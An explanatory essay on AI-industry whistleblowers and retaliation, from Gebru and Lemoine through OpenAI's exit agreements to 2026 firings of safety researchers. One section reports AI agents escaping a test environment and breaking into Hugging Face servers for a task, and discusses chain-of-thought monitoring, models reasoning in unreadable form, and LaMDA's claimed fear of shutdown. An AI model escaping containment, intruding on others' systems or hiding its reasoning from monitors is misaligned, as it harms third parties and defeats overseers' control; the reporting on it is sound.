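She and colleagues inside and outside Google had written a paper on large language models, the systems trained on vast amounts of text that now power chatbots. They warned that the models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudices from the text, and that their makers collect too much of it to check properly. Google asked her to withdraw the paper. She sent her managers a list of conditions for staying, and emailed an internal group for women and their allies to criticise the company's record on diversity. Her employment at Google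 ended within days.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, said that Gebru had resigned. He said that the authors had not left enough time for the company's review and that the paper ignored recent work on reducing the problems it described. According to Dean, Gebru then threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru said that Google had fired her for the email to her colleagues.

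Google's own message to Gebru supports much of her account. In the message, quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, a manager accepted her resignation but wrote that her employment should end sooner than she had proposed because parts of her email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru may well have offered to leave under certain conditions, but Google chose the date and gave her criticism as the reason. This does not prove that the company wanted to suppress the paper's conclusions.

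By that Friday, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them at Google, had signed a letter supporting Gebru (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. By then Google had also fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, whom it accused of moving confidential files. Mitchell is credited on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

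Gebru was closer to an internal protester than to a whistleblower, though people often call her a whistleblower. The paper relied on published research and exposed no secret about Google's products. A law that protects people who report hidden wrongdoing would probably have done little for her, even if Google treated her badly.

### Blake Lemoine and the problem of mistaken warnings

Google also employed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who spent part of 2022 testing a chatbot system called LaMDA for hate speech. Its replies included claims that it was a person and was afraid of being switched off. After exchanging thousands of messages with it, Lemoine concluded that it was sentient, meaning it could have feelings and experiences.

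He first reported this internally, with transcripts of nine conversations and a written argument. Google's reviewers, who included ethicists and engineers, told him the evidence did not support his claim. In early June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and days later he went public in the Washington Post. Google fired him in July after seven years and called his claims "wholly unfounded".

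Outside experts also rejected Lemoine's claim that Google's chatbot was sentient. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Mitchell, who had no reason to defend Google, said that such systems only model how people express themselves in text. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the claim "nonsense on stilts".

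They had good grounds. Google had trained LaMDA on human conversations and tuned it to give answers that people rated highly, so it would produce a moving speech about its fear of death whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine also asked leading questions. He once told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked whether that was true, so its agreement was very weak evidence. These objections apply to Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was already sentient, and they don't show that no AI system ever could be.

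People who think the law should not protect AI whistleblowers too generously can cite his case. Sincere, well-placed insiders can be mistaken. They may know one part of a system well but misunderstand the rest, or become attached to an idea that all their colleagues reject. A public false alarm can damage a company that has done nothing wrong, and too many false alarms may lead people to ignore accurate warnings.

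The usual reply is that the law can require a reasonable belief instead of a correct one. Suppose an engineer is 70% sure that a product is dangerous. If the law protected only accurate warnings, she would face a 30% chance of losing her job with no legal remedy, so she would be wise to wait until she was certain, which might be only after an accident. But her employer could often check her concern in a few days.

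Lemoine was sincere, but he would probably fail the reasonable-belief test. Reasonable experts can disagree, but people with similar knowledge overwhelmingly thought that the transcripts could not support his conclusion. He would also have had trouble naming a law that Google had broken or a danger to the public, and he had published confidential conversations instead of taking them to a regulator. The standard would still protect the engineer who was 70% sure and turned out to be wrong.

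### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft who worked on AI products for retail customers, made a claim that people could check for themselves. In late 2023 he began testing Copilot Designer, which made pictures from written descriptions using a model from OpenAI, Microsoft's business partner.

Jones found that it could produce violent and sexual pictures even when the user had not asked for them. His main example was the prompt "car accident", which sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman alongside the wreck. He reported the problem to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to executives in charge of the product. He also published an open letter, which Microsoft asked him to take down, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

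Jones tried for three months to get the problem fixed, and met Senate staff in February 2024. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Fortune (2024) reported that the agency confirmed receiving the letter but would not comment further. Microsoft said that it had "robust internal reporting channels" for such concerns.

Reporters at CNBC, the business news channel, typed in the prompts and got similar pictures, so nobody had to take Jones's word for it and he did not have to leak any documents. Within days Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts, although CNBC could still get bloody scenes from "car accident". This partial success came much faster than Haugen's. Jones's case was relatively easy because anyone could use the product and see the harm on the screen. An employee worried about an unreleased model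 could not ask a journalist to try it.

### Robert Gruendel and the humanoid robots

Figure AI, a Californian start-up, makes humanoid robots that it hopes to put in workplaces and homes. Robert Gruendel, its head of product safety, had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety. Figure fired him in September 2025, days after he made what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints". That month investors valued the company at $39 billion.

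Gruendel sued on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in California. He alleges that impact tests showed the company's Figure 02 robot could hit a person hard enough to fracture a skull, and that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door. *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports his claim that executives dismissed several of his proposals for reducing the risks because they were rushing the robot to market. He also accuses the company of gutting a safety plan it had shown to prospective investors.

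Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. Gruendel says the company cited a change in business direction when it fired him. Proving that would help his case, because courts often treat a change of explanation as a sign of pretext. The timing also helps his case, although an employer can have a genuine reason to dismiss someone who has just complained.

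His warning fits existing law much better than Gebru's or Lemoine's. Workplace safety rules cover machines that can injure employees, engineers can measure the force of a blow, and a court can order Figure to produce its test results. The case seems to have had no reported ruling as of December 2026, so his allegations remain unproven.

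## How did OpenAI's exit agreements come to light in 2024?

The most important thing OpenAI employees revealed when they spoke up in 2024 was a contract that forbade people who left the company from criticising it or telling others what they had signed. The employees disclosed few facts about OpenAI's technology, unlike Robert Gruendel, who disclosed the results of his impact tests.

### How the agreements worked

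OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, paid its staff partly in units of a linked holding company. Employees at technology companies normally think of vested equity as money they have already earned. At OpenAI they could still lose it:

1. An employee who received units accepted a grant agreement. One line in it required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or forfeit their vested units.
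2. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue, so few people gave the line much thought.
3. When the employee resigned, OpenAI sent her the release, which turned out to include a non-disparagement clause and a secrecy clause.
4. If she refused to sign, she could lose all her vested units. If she signed and later broke the terms, OpenAI could try to recover them.

A redacted set of exit papers from OpenAI (2024) contains the full wording of the agreement. The employee promised not to make "disparaging" statements meant to harm the company's reputation, and the clause had no end date. She also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and she was liable if one of them talked. She gave up her existing legal claims against OpenAI, including any for whistleblowing, and agreed to take disputes to private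 arbitration. In return she kept the equity she already had.

The release did allow her to give information to government agencies, so she could have told a regulator that OpenAI had skipped a safety test. But she risked her savings if she told a newspaper that the company was careless, even if she relied only on public facts.

OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases reviewed by Vox, the offer expired after seven days, although the grant agreement allowed 60. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Employees who signed the release nevertheless declared that they were doing so voluntarily and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

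One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, warning that he would be unable to take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can turn their equity into cash. Someone shut out of every sale would have kept the units but might never have received any money for them, because they might not pay out in any other way. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) states on its first page that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to do so.

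### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told chief executive Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as AI systems "generally smarter than humans".

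Kokotajlo and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and left without signing the exit agreement. By his estimate, the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI, so he could not reveal its technical secrets. But he could talk about the release because he had not signed it, while those who had could hardly complain about it without breaking it. He wrote on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had given up the equity to keep his right to criticise.

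Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox on 17 May. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, she wrote that they forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives". Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause allowing it to do so should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

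Piper then obtained more documents. The holding company's papers, which Altman signed in April 2023, contained the 60-day rule. Another clause let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Altman may have signed a long legal document without reading every clause. Kwon's position is harder to explain, because he signed an exit letter that stated the condition in one plain sentence. OpenAI did not tell Vox how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge.

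On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it, except where OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Kokotajlo got his equity back.

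OpenAI released former employees less consistently than it had announced. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their accounts in *OpenAI #8*. Some emails released the person from the clause, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, a weaker assurance that leaves the contract in place. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that he had received a release but thought he was still forbidden to admit that the agreement had existed, so he had to ask the company for permission to say that he was free to speak.

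Former staff also worried about tender offers. CNBC found that in at least two offers, former employees could sell only $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million. OpenAI had assured Vox that former employees could sell at the same price as everyone else, but that assurance didn't cover how much they could sell. OpenAI removed the lower limit for former employees later in June.

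### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know much more about the risks of their systems than they are required to disclose, and that until governments oversee these companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.

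Seven people signed the letter by name. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signers asked companies to commit to four principles:

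1. **No gag on criticism.** A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. **An anonymous channel.** It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. **Open criticism.** It will let staff raise such concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
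4. **Public disclosure as a last resort.** It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Few people defended bans on criticizing a former employer once the OpenAI papers were public. A company can still have a fair reason to agree with someone that neither will criticize the other, such as settling a bitter dispute. Outlawing these clauses also might not make much difference. Beth Barnes, who signed OpenAI's release and later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, said the clause had little effect on what she said. She thought confidentiality agreements were a bigger obstacle, because they cover any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company. She also mentioned informal pressure, such as a company making life harder for a critic's friends who still work there.

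Hilton gave the best argument for an anonymous channel. AI companies make voluntary safety commitments, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for dangerous abilities. If a team doesn't get enough time to test properly, outsiders have no good way to find out, and an employee who notices can complain only to the company that broke the commitment. But a detailed report from a team of six may give away its author, and an investigator can't easily question someone who stays anonymous. The United States also had no AI safety regulator to receive the reports. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), but the signers had asked for a channel that also reached people outside the company.

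Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought AI researchers had always been free to discuss the dangers in public, with their bosses' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's staff felt so free, and the letter gives his doubt some support, because all four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously. A company can also promise a culture of open criticism without changing anything, because nobody can easily check whether it has kept the promise.

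People disagreed most about public disclosure. Achiam thought the principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal secrets on their own judgement. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings, which would leave them knowing less about the dangers. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, a rival AI developer, replied that colleagues there asked for her views on launches even though she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply answers only part of the objection, since raising concerns inside a company does not make its secrets public.

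Saunders and Ziegler defended the principle as a way to make companies build a proper internal process. Under the letter's terms, staff would have to use that process first once it existed, and should never release more than necessary. Mowshowitz agreed that companies needed some pressure of this kind but thought the principle went too far. He preferred an honour system in which someone who believes the danger is great enough breaks the rules and accepts the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist that person.

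Achiam exaggerated, but the principle has a serious gap. The employee alone would decide whether the company's process was adequate or had failed, and the letter does not require the employee's belief to be reasonable. Blake Lemoine went to the press after Google's reviewers rejected his claim that a chatbot was sentient. If sentience counts as a risk, he could have argued that the principle protected him.

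Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, complained that the signers offered few specifics. He found one specific claim in the New York Times article about them, where Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first, but after the article appeared it confirmed that a trial in India had used an early version that the companies' joint safety board had not reviewed. Kokotajlo was right about the one claim that others could check, though the trial seems to have harmed nobody.

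### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers also took OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency to which Frances Haugen had complained about Facebook. They filed a complaint in June 2024 and sent a letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July. Their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, announced the case in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024).

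They relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement for that purpose breaks the rule, and so does threatening to enforce one. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's various agreements:

- had non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities;
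- made staff keep the agreements themselves secret;
- made staff give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The published exit release supports the allegation about rewards better than the one about consent. The release expressly allowed people to give information to any federal agency, which weakens the claim about consent, although OpenAI's other agreements may have lacked that exception. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and employees who signed the release waived "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that waived such rewards.

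Dropping the clauses in May would not necessarily have protected OpenAI from an SEC penalty. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC penalized the contractor KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact the people who had signed.

One of the lawyers told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Senator Chuck Grassley said the policies appeared to have "a chilling effect" on whistleblowers (Associated Press, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). In a letter to Altman, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had asked for permission to talk to federal authorities, and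 how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. As of December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. Grassley later sponsored a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

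Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or most important methods. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some board members. Human resources gave him a formal warning and, by his account, told him it was racist to worry about Chinese spying.

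Months later, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner over a planning document he had shared with outside researchers. He said he had removed the sensitive material and that colleagues often shared documents this way. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028, but he said OpenAI had already published a similar timetable. He also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo.

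OpenAI denied this. A spokeswoman said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). She was responding to questions about a break-in in early 2023, when a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI said it had dealt with the break-in and told the board before Aschenbrenner joined, so either he meant a different incident or one of the two accounts has the order of events wrong.

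Both explanations for his dismissal may be partly true. Even by his own account, he had shared a document that gave OpenAI a reason to discipline him, and the memo made the punishment worse. If OpenAI did tell him that the memo had this effect, the leak was at least partly a pretext. But neither side has published a record of the conversation, and the timing could not have proved his account, because months separated the memo from the dismissal.

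Aschenbrenner's memo to the board was an internal report, and a board can hardly oversee a company's security if staff get into trouble for telling it about weaknesses. He said OpenAI dismissed him shortly before equity worth nearly $1 million would have vested, and offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers. He refused and lost the equity.

### Testimony to the Senate

On 17 September 2024, Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, who had questioned Haugen three years earlier. Saunders said that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. His testimony supports Aschenbrenner's view of the company's security, but it doesn't show why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. Saunders had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to make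 responsible decisions about AGI.

He testified alongside Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had voted to remove Altman in November 2023; Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired after Timnit Gebru's exit; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Toner told the senators that people inside the leading companies took the prospect of AGI much more seriously than most outsiders did. The former insiders asked for legal protection for whistleblowers, among other measures, but Congress did not pass any that year.

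### Suchir Balaji

Suchir Balaji objected to how OpenAI trained its models. He left the company in August 2024 after nearly four years as a researcher, and told the New York Times that October that he believed it had broken copyright law by training on other people's work. OpenAI replied that its use of publicly available data was lawful. The courts had not settled the question, so Balaji was giving a legal opinion, informed by his own work on the training data, about a practice that was already widely known.

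Balaji died in his San Francisco apartment in November 2024, at age 26. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and the police found no evidence of homicide. His parents dispute the finding and have hired their own experts.

No public evidence connects anyone at OpenAI with his death. But many people online quickly decided that someone had murdered him to protect the company, and Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, wrote that the death did not seem like a suicide. In *Antitrust*, a company kills a young programmer to keep its secrets, which may help explain why the idea seemed plausible to people who knew little about the case.

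### What changed afterwards

OpenAI stopped using equity to keep former employees from criticising it, and later published a policy for reporting concerns. Former employees have criticised the company freely since, and Kokotajlo went on to lead the team that wrote *AI 2027*. Former employees are still bound by confidentiality agreements, so calling the company reckless carries less legal risk for them than releasing internal documents to prove it.

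The scandal also led Anthropic to review its own contracts. It acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, said it would not enforce them, and began removing them from its standard paperwork.

Google DeepMind was slower. In November 2026, Google agreed to drop the clause that its London staff were protesting, but only for new hires.

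## What happened to AI company staff who raised safety concerns in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI fired at least four employees who had raised safety concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, and each time it said the dismissal was for another reason. Since 2024, people who leave OpenAI have been able to criticise it without losing the equity they have already earned, but current employees can still lose their jobs.

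### The executive who opposed erotica on ChatGPT

In January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to offer erotica on ChatGPT. She had also raised concerns about child safety, and the company fired her within weeks of her objections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO.

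The timing looks suspicious but proves little, because a safety executive probably objects to something most months, so almost any dismissal would come soon after an objection. The date of the male employee's complaint would be more useful. If he complained before she opposed the launch, it would be harder to argue that someone invented the complaint to punish her. But OpenAI could also have believed a false complaint in good faith, or used a true one as an excuse to dismiss her for opposing the launch.

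Her opposition to the launch was mostly internal protest, because her colleagues already knew what the company was planning. Raising her child-safety concerns may have counted as an internal report, if she told her superiors something they did not know.

A researcher resigned from OpenAI after two years, at about the time the executive's dismissal became public. She explained in a New York Times essay that she had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising strategy for ChatGPT, which she thought could lead to users being manipulated. Resigning let her give her own reason for leaving before the company gave one.

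### Two warnings before the July breach

In July, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment. The agents then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get information for a task, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

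Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the New York Times reported this exchange, and members of Congress later cited it in a letter to the company.

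This AI case is the closest to Roger Boisjoly's. The employees reported a specific weakness to people who could have fixed it, and the managers put the schedule first. But the employees had warned about poor monitoring in general, and the breach does not by itself show that better monitoring would have prevented it.

On 29 October, OpenAI said it had run its new monitors on a replay of the incident and that they had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but the company already knew what had happened when it ran the replay. The rate of false alarms also matters, because staff who get hundreds a day may ignore a real one.

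On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but neither was as open as the members had asked, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). OpenAI's reply, dated 31 August, did not mention the two employees' warnings.

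If the employees had gone to a government agency before the breach, they might have had no legal protection. Sayidali and colleagues give a nearly identical situation as an example of a warning that current law may not cover.

### A thousand signatures and a resignation

Later in July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, so that safety work could catch up. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) calls this idea "pacing". The signers included 394 OpenAI employees, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

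The letter was a protest, and signing it did not require anyone to disclose a secret. It showed outsiders how many insiders were worried, which they could not have learned from one person's resignation. Some executives of the leading companies also called for a slowdown.

The breach at OpenAI also contributed to a researcher's resignation from its rival Anthropic. The researcher publicly warned about where AI was heading, including the threat of systems going rogue. The warning, which NPR covered in September, drew attention from lawmakers and others outside the field. It seems to have been mainly about the technology as a whole, which would make it closer to protest than to whistleblowing.

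On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give more access to outside evaluators, independent organisations that test AI models or examine a developer's safety practices. Anthropic had already made a similar promise. OpenAI had let researchers from two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the July breach. Less than three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI fired the employee who had been METR's technical contact.

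### The search for a leak

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October, when the Wall Street Journal first reported their dismissals. All three had studied how people can monitor AI models. Many models write out their reasoning in words, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can read the chain of thought and may find, for example, a plan to cheat on a test. This stops working if the model does its important reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

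The three started a paper on the subject with researchers from across the industry before they joined OpenAI. In their letter, they write that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said publicly that this kind of monitoring is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises later Wall Street Journal reporting.

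That month the company's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team suspected them of passing details of OpenAI's model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Constantin reports that the team found the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt.

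Signal's disappearing messages delete themselves after a set time. An employer can reasonably object to staff using them for work, because it loses any record of what they shared. But many people who know about computer security also use them for ordinary conversations, so the setting shows only that messages might be missing. Unless somebody kept a copy, the deleted messages can't help OpenAI prove a leak or help the researchers prove their innocence.

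The chats are harder to interpret because OpenAI had invited Greenblatt's employer, Redwood, to examine its records. An OpenAI employee working on the investigation could have had a good reason to talk to someone at Redwood, but the invitation would not have covered every subject or every private conversation.

The three deny leaking to The Information and say they do not know who did. They say the article damaged their work persuading AI companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a different employee with the same aims might have thought publicity would help. In its public statements, OpenAI accuses them of mishandling information but does not say they were The Information's source.

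### What each of them says happened

Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he studied why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. During the investigation of the July breach, he was the technical point of contact for METR. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

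Korbak says the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He says nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing.

Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and also worked on the investigation at OpenAI. He was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, and he checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.

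Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. In 2025 she returned to OpenAI, where she had once interned, and helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing". She says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email.

By Wang's account, OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove the access, but IT did not. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she accidentally opened a sensitive one. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

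Wang's account should be the easiest of the three to check. If it is true, OpenAI's systems should hold dated records of her two requests to IT and her message to the executive. If she opened many of the executive's emails, the systems may have recorded that too. The fired researchers also mention a rumour that somebody had shared a board-level memo. They say OpenAI never raised it with them, so they could not respond.

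### What OpenAI says

OpenAI told reporters on 1 October that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, the three posted their letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The company replied the next morning that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Chan reports.

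The company has given few details. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the firings with METR or the July breach. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The statement to NPR could mean that their contact with METR was part of the problem, which would fit Korbak's account, or that the company was referring only to other conduct.

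OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. It may have good reasons, since describing a secret can reveal part of it and publishing accusations against former staff may lead to a lawsuit. But it could still have given each of the three a written explanation in private, which Korbak says he never received.

The researchers' account has gaps too. They left the phone search and the Signal chats out of their letter, although they knew about both when they wrote it. They also haven't published the messages in which Balesni checked in with his managers or Wang asked IT to remove her access. They may no longer have copies, since people who lose their jobs normally lose their work accounts, and publishing the messages could break their confidentiality agreements.

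The two sides contradict each other most clearly about the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was still writing its policies as the work went on. A dated copy of the policy would help show whether OpenAI punished people for breaking a rule it wrote after the conversations took place.

### Why pretext is hard to prove or rule out

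Korbak, Balesni and Wang say the official reasons were a pretext, and Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term corporate interests. To establish this, they would have to show that OpenAI would have kept them if they had broken the same rules but held different views. OpenAI could best answer by showing that it also dismissed people for similar conduct who had never raised concerns.

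Suppose 50 employees had chatted with outsiders in the same way, ten of them had criticised the company's safety practices, and the company dismissed three of the 50, all critics. If the company had chosen at random, the probability that all three would be critics is 10/50 × 9/49 × 8/48, or about 0.6%, so this outcome would be strong evidence that the criticism affected who was dismissed.

But the calculation depends on whom the company investigated. If it searched only the critics' phones, it could find violations only among critics, even if it then applied its rules fairly. Such a search might be retaliation, or it might have an innocent explanation. A company looking for the source of an article about monitoring would naturally start with people who worked on monitoring and talked to outsiders, and those people are also the most likely to complain when monitoring gets worse. To judge OpenAI's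 case, outsiders would need to know how many other employees it asked to unlock their phones, and why it chose them.

The timing supports both sides, because the firings came soon after a summer in which safety staff had pressed the company hard, but also a month after an apparent leak. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July letter, so support for a slowdown cannot by itself explain why the company fired these three. They were unusual, however, in how closely they worked with people outside the company.

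OpenAI also says it "strongly" agrees with the researchers' recommendations to bring in outside auditors, keep models monitorable and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts. This makes it less likely that the company fired them simply for holding these opinions. But OpenAI could agree with all three recommendations and still want its employees to tell evaluators less.

The company's leaders may have found a real violation and punished it more severely because they were tired of the people involved. Leopold Aschenbrenner described his 2024 dismissal from OpenAI in much the same way.

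A lawsuit could answer some of these questions, because each side could demand documents and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the researchers wrote to, could also compare the evidence with earlier cases without publishing secrets.

### How freely should staff talk to outside evaluators?

An evaluator depends on insiders because it may not know which records to ask for. Suppose METR asks a company why its monitor missed an attack. The reason might be that a new model design leaves less of its reasoning in readable text. METR needs to know this to judge the risk, but a competitor would also like to know it. The employee who answers has to decide how much to say, often quickly and without a lawyer present.

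Companies have a strong case for controlling these conversations. They can use a contract to set out what material an evaluator may see and how the evaluator must protect it, but a private chat bypasses those terms. OpenAI also had recent cause to worry about spying. A few weeks before the firings, authorities had arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

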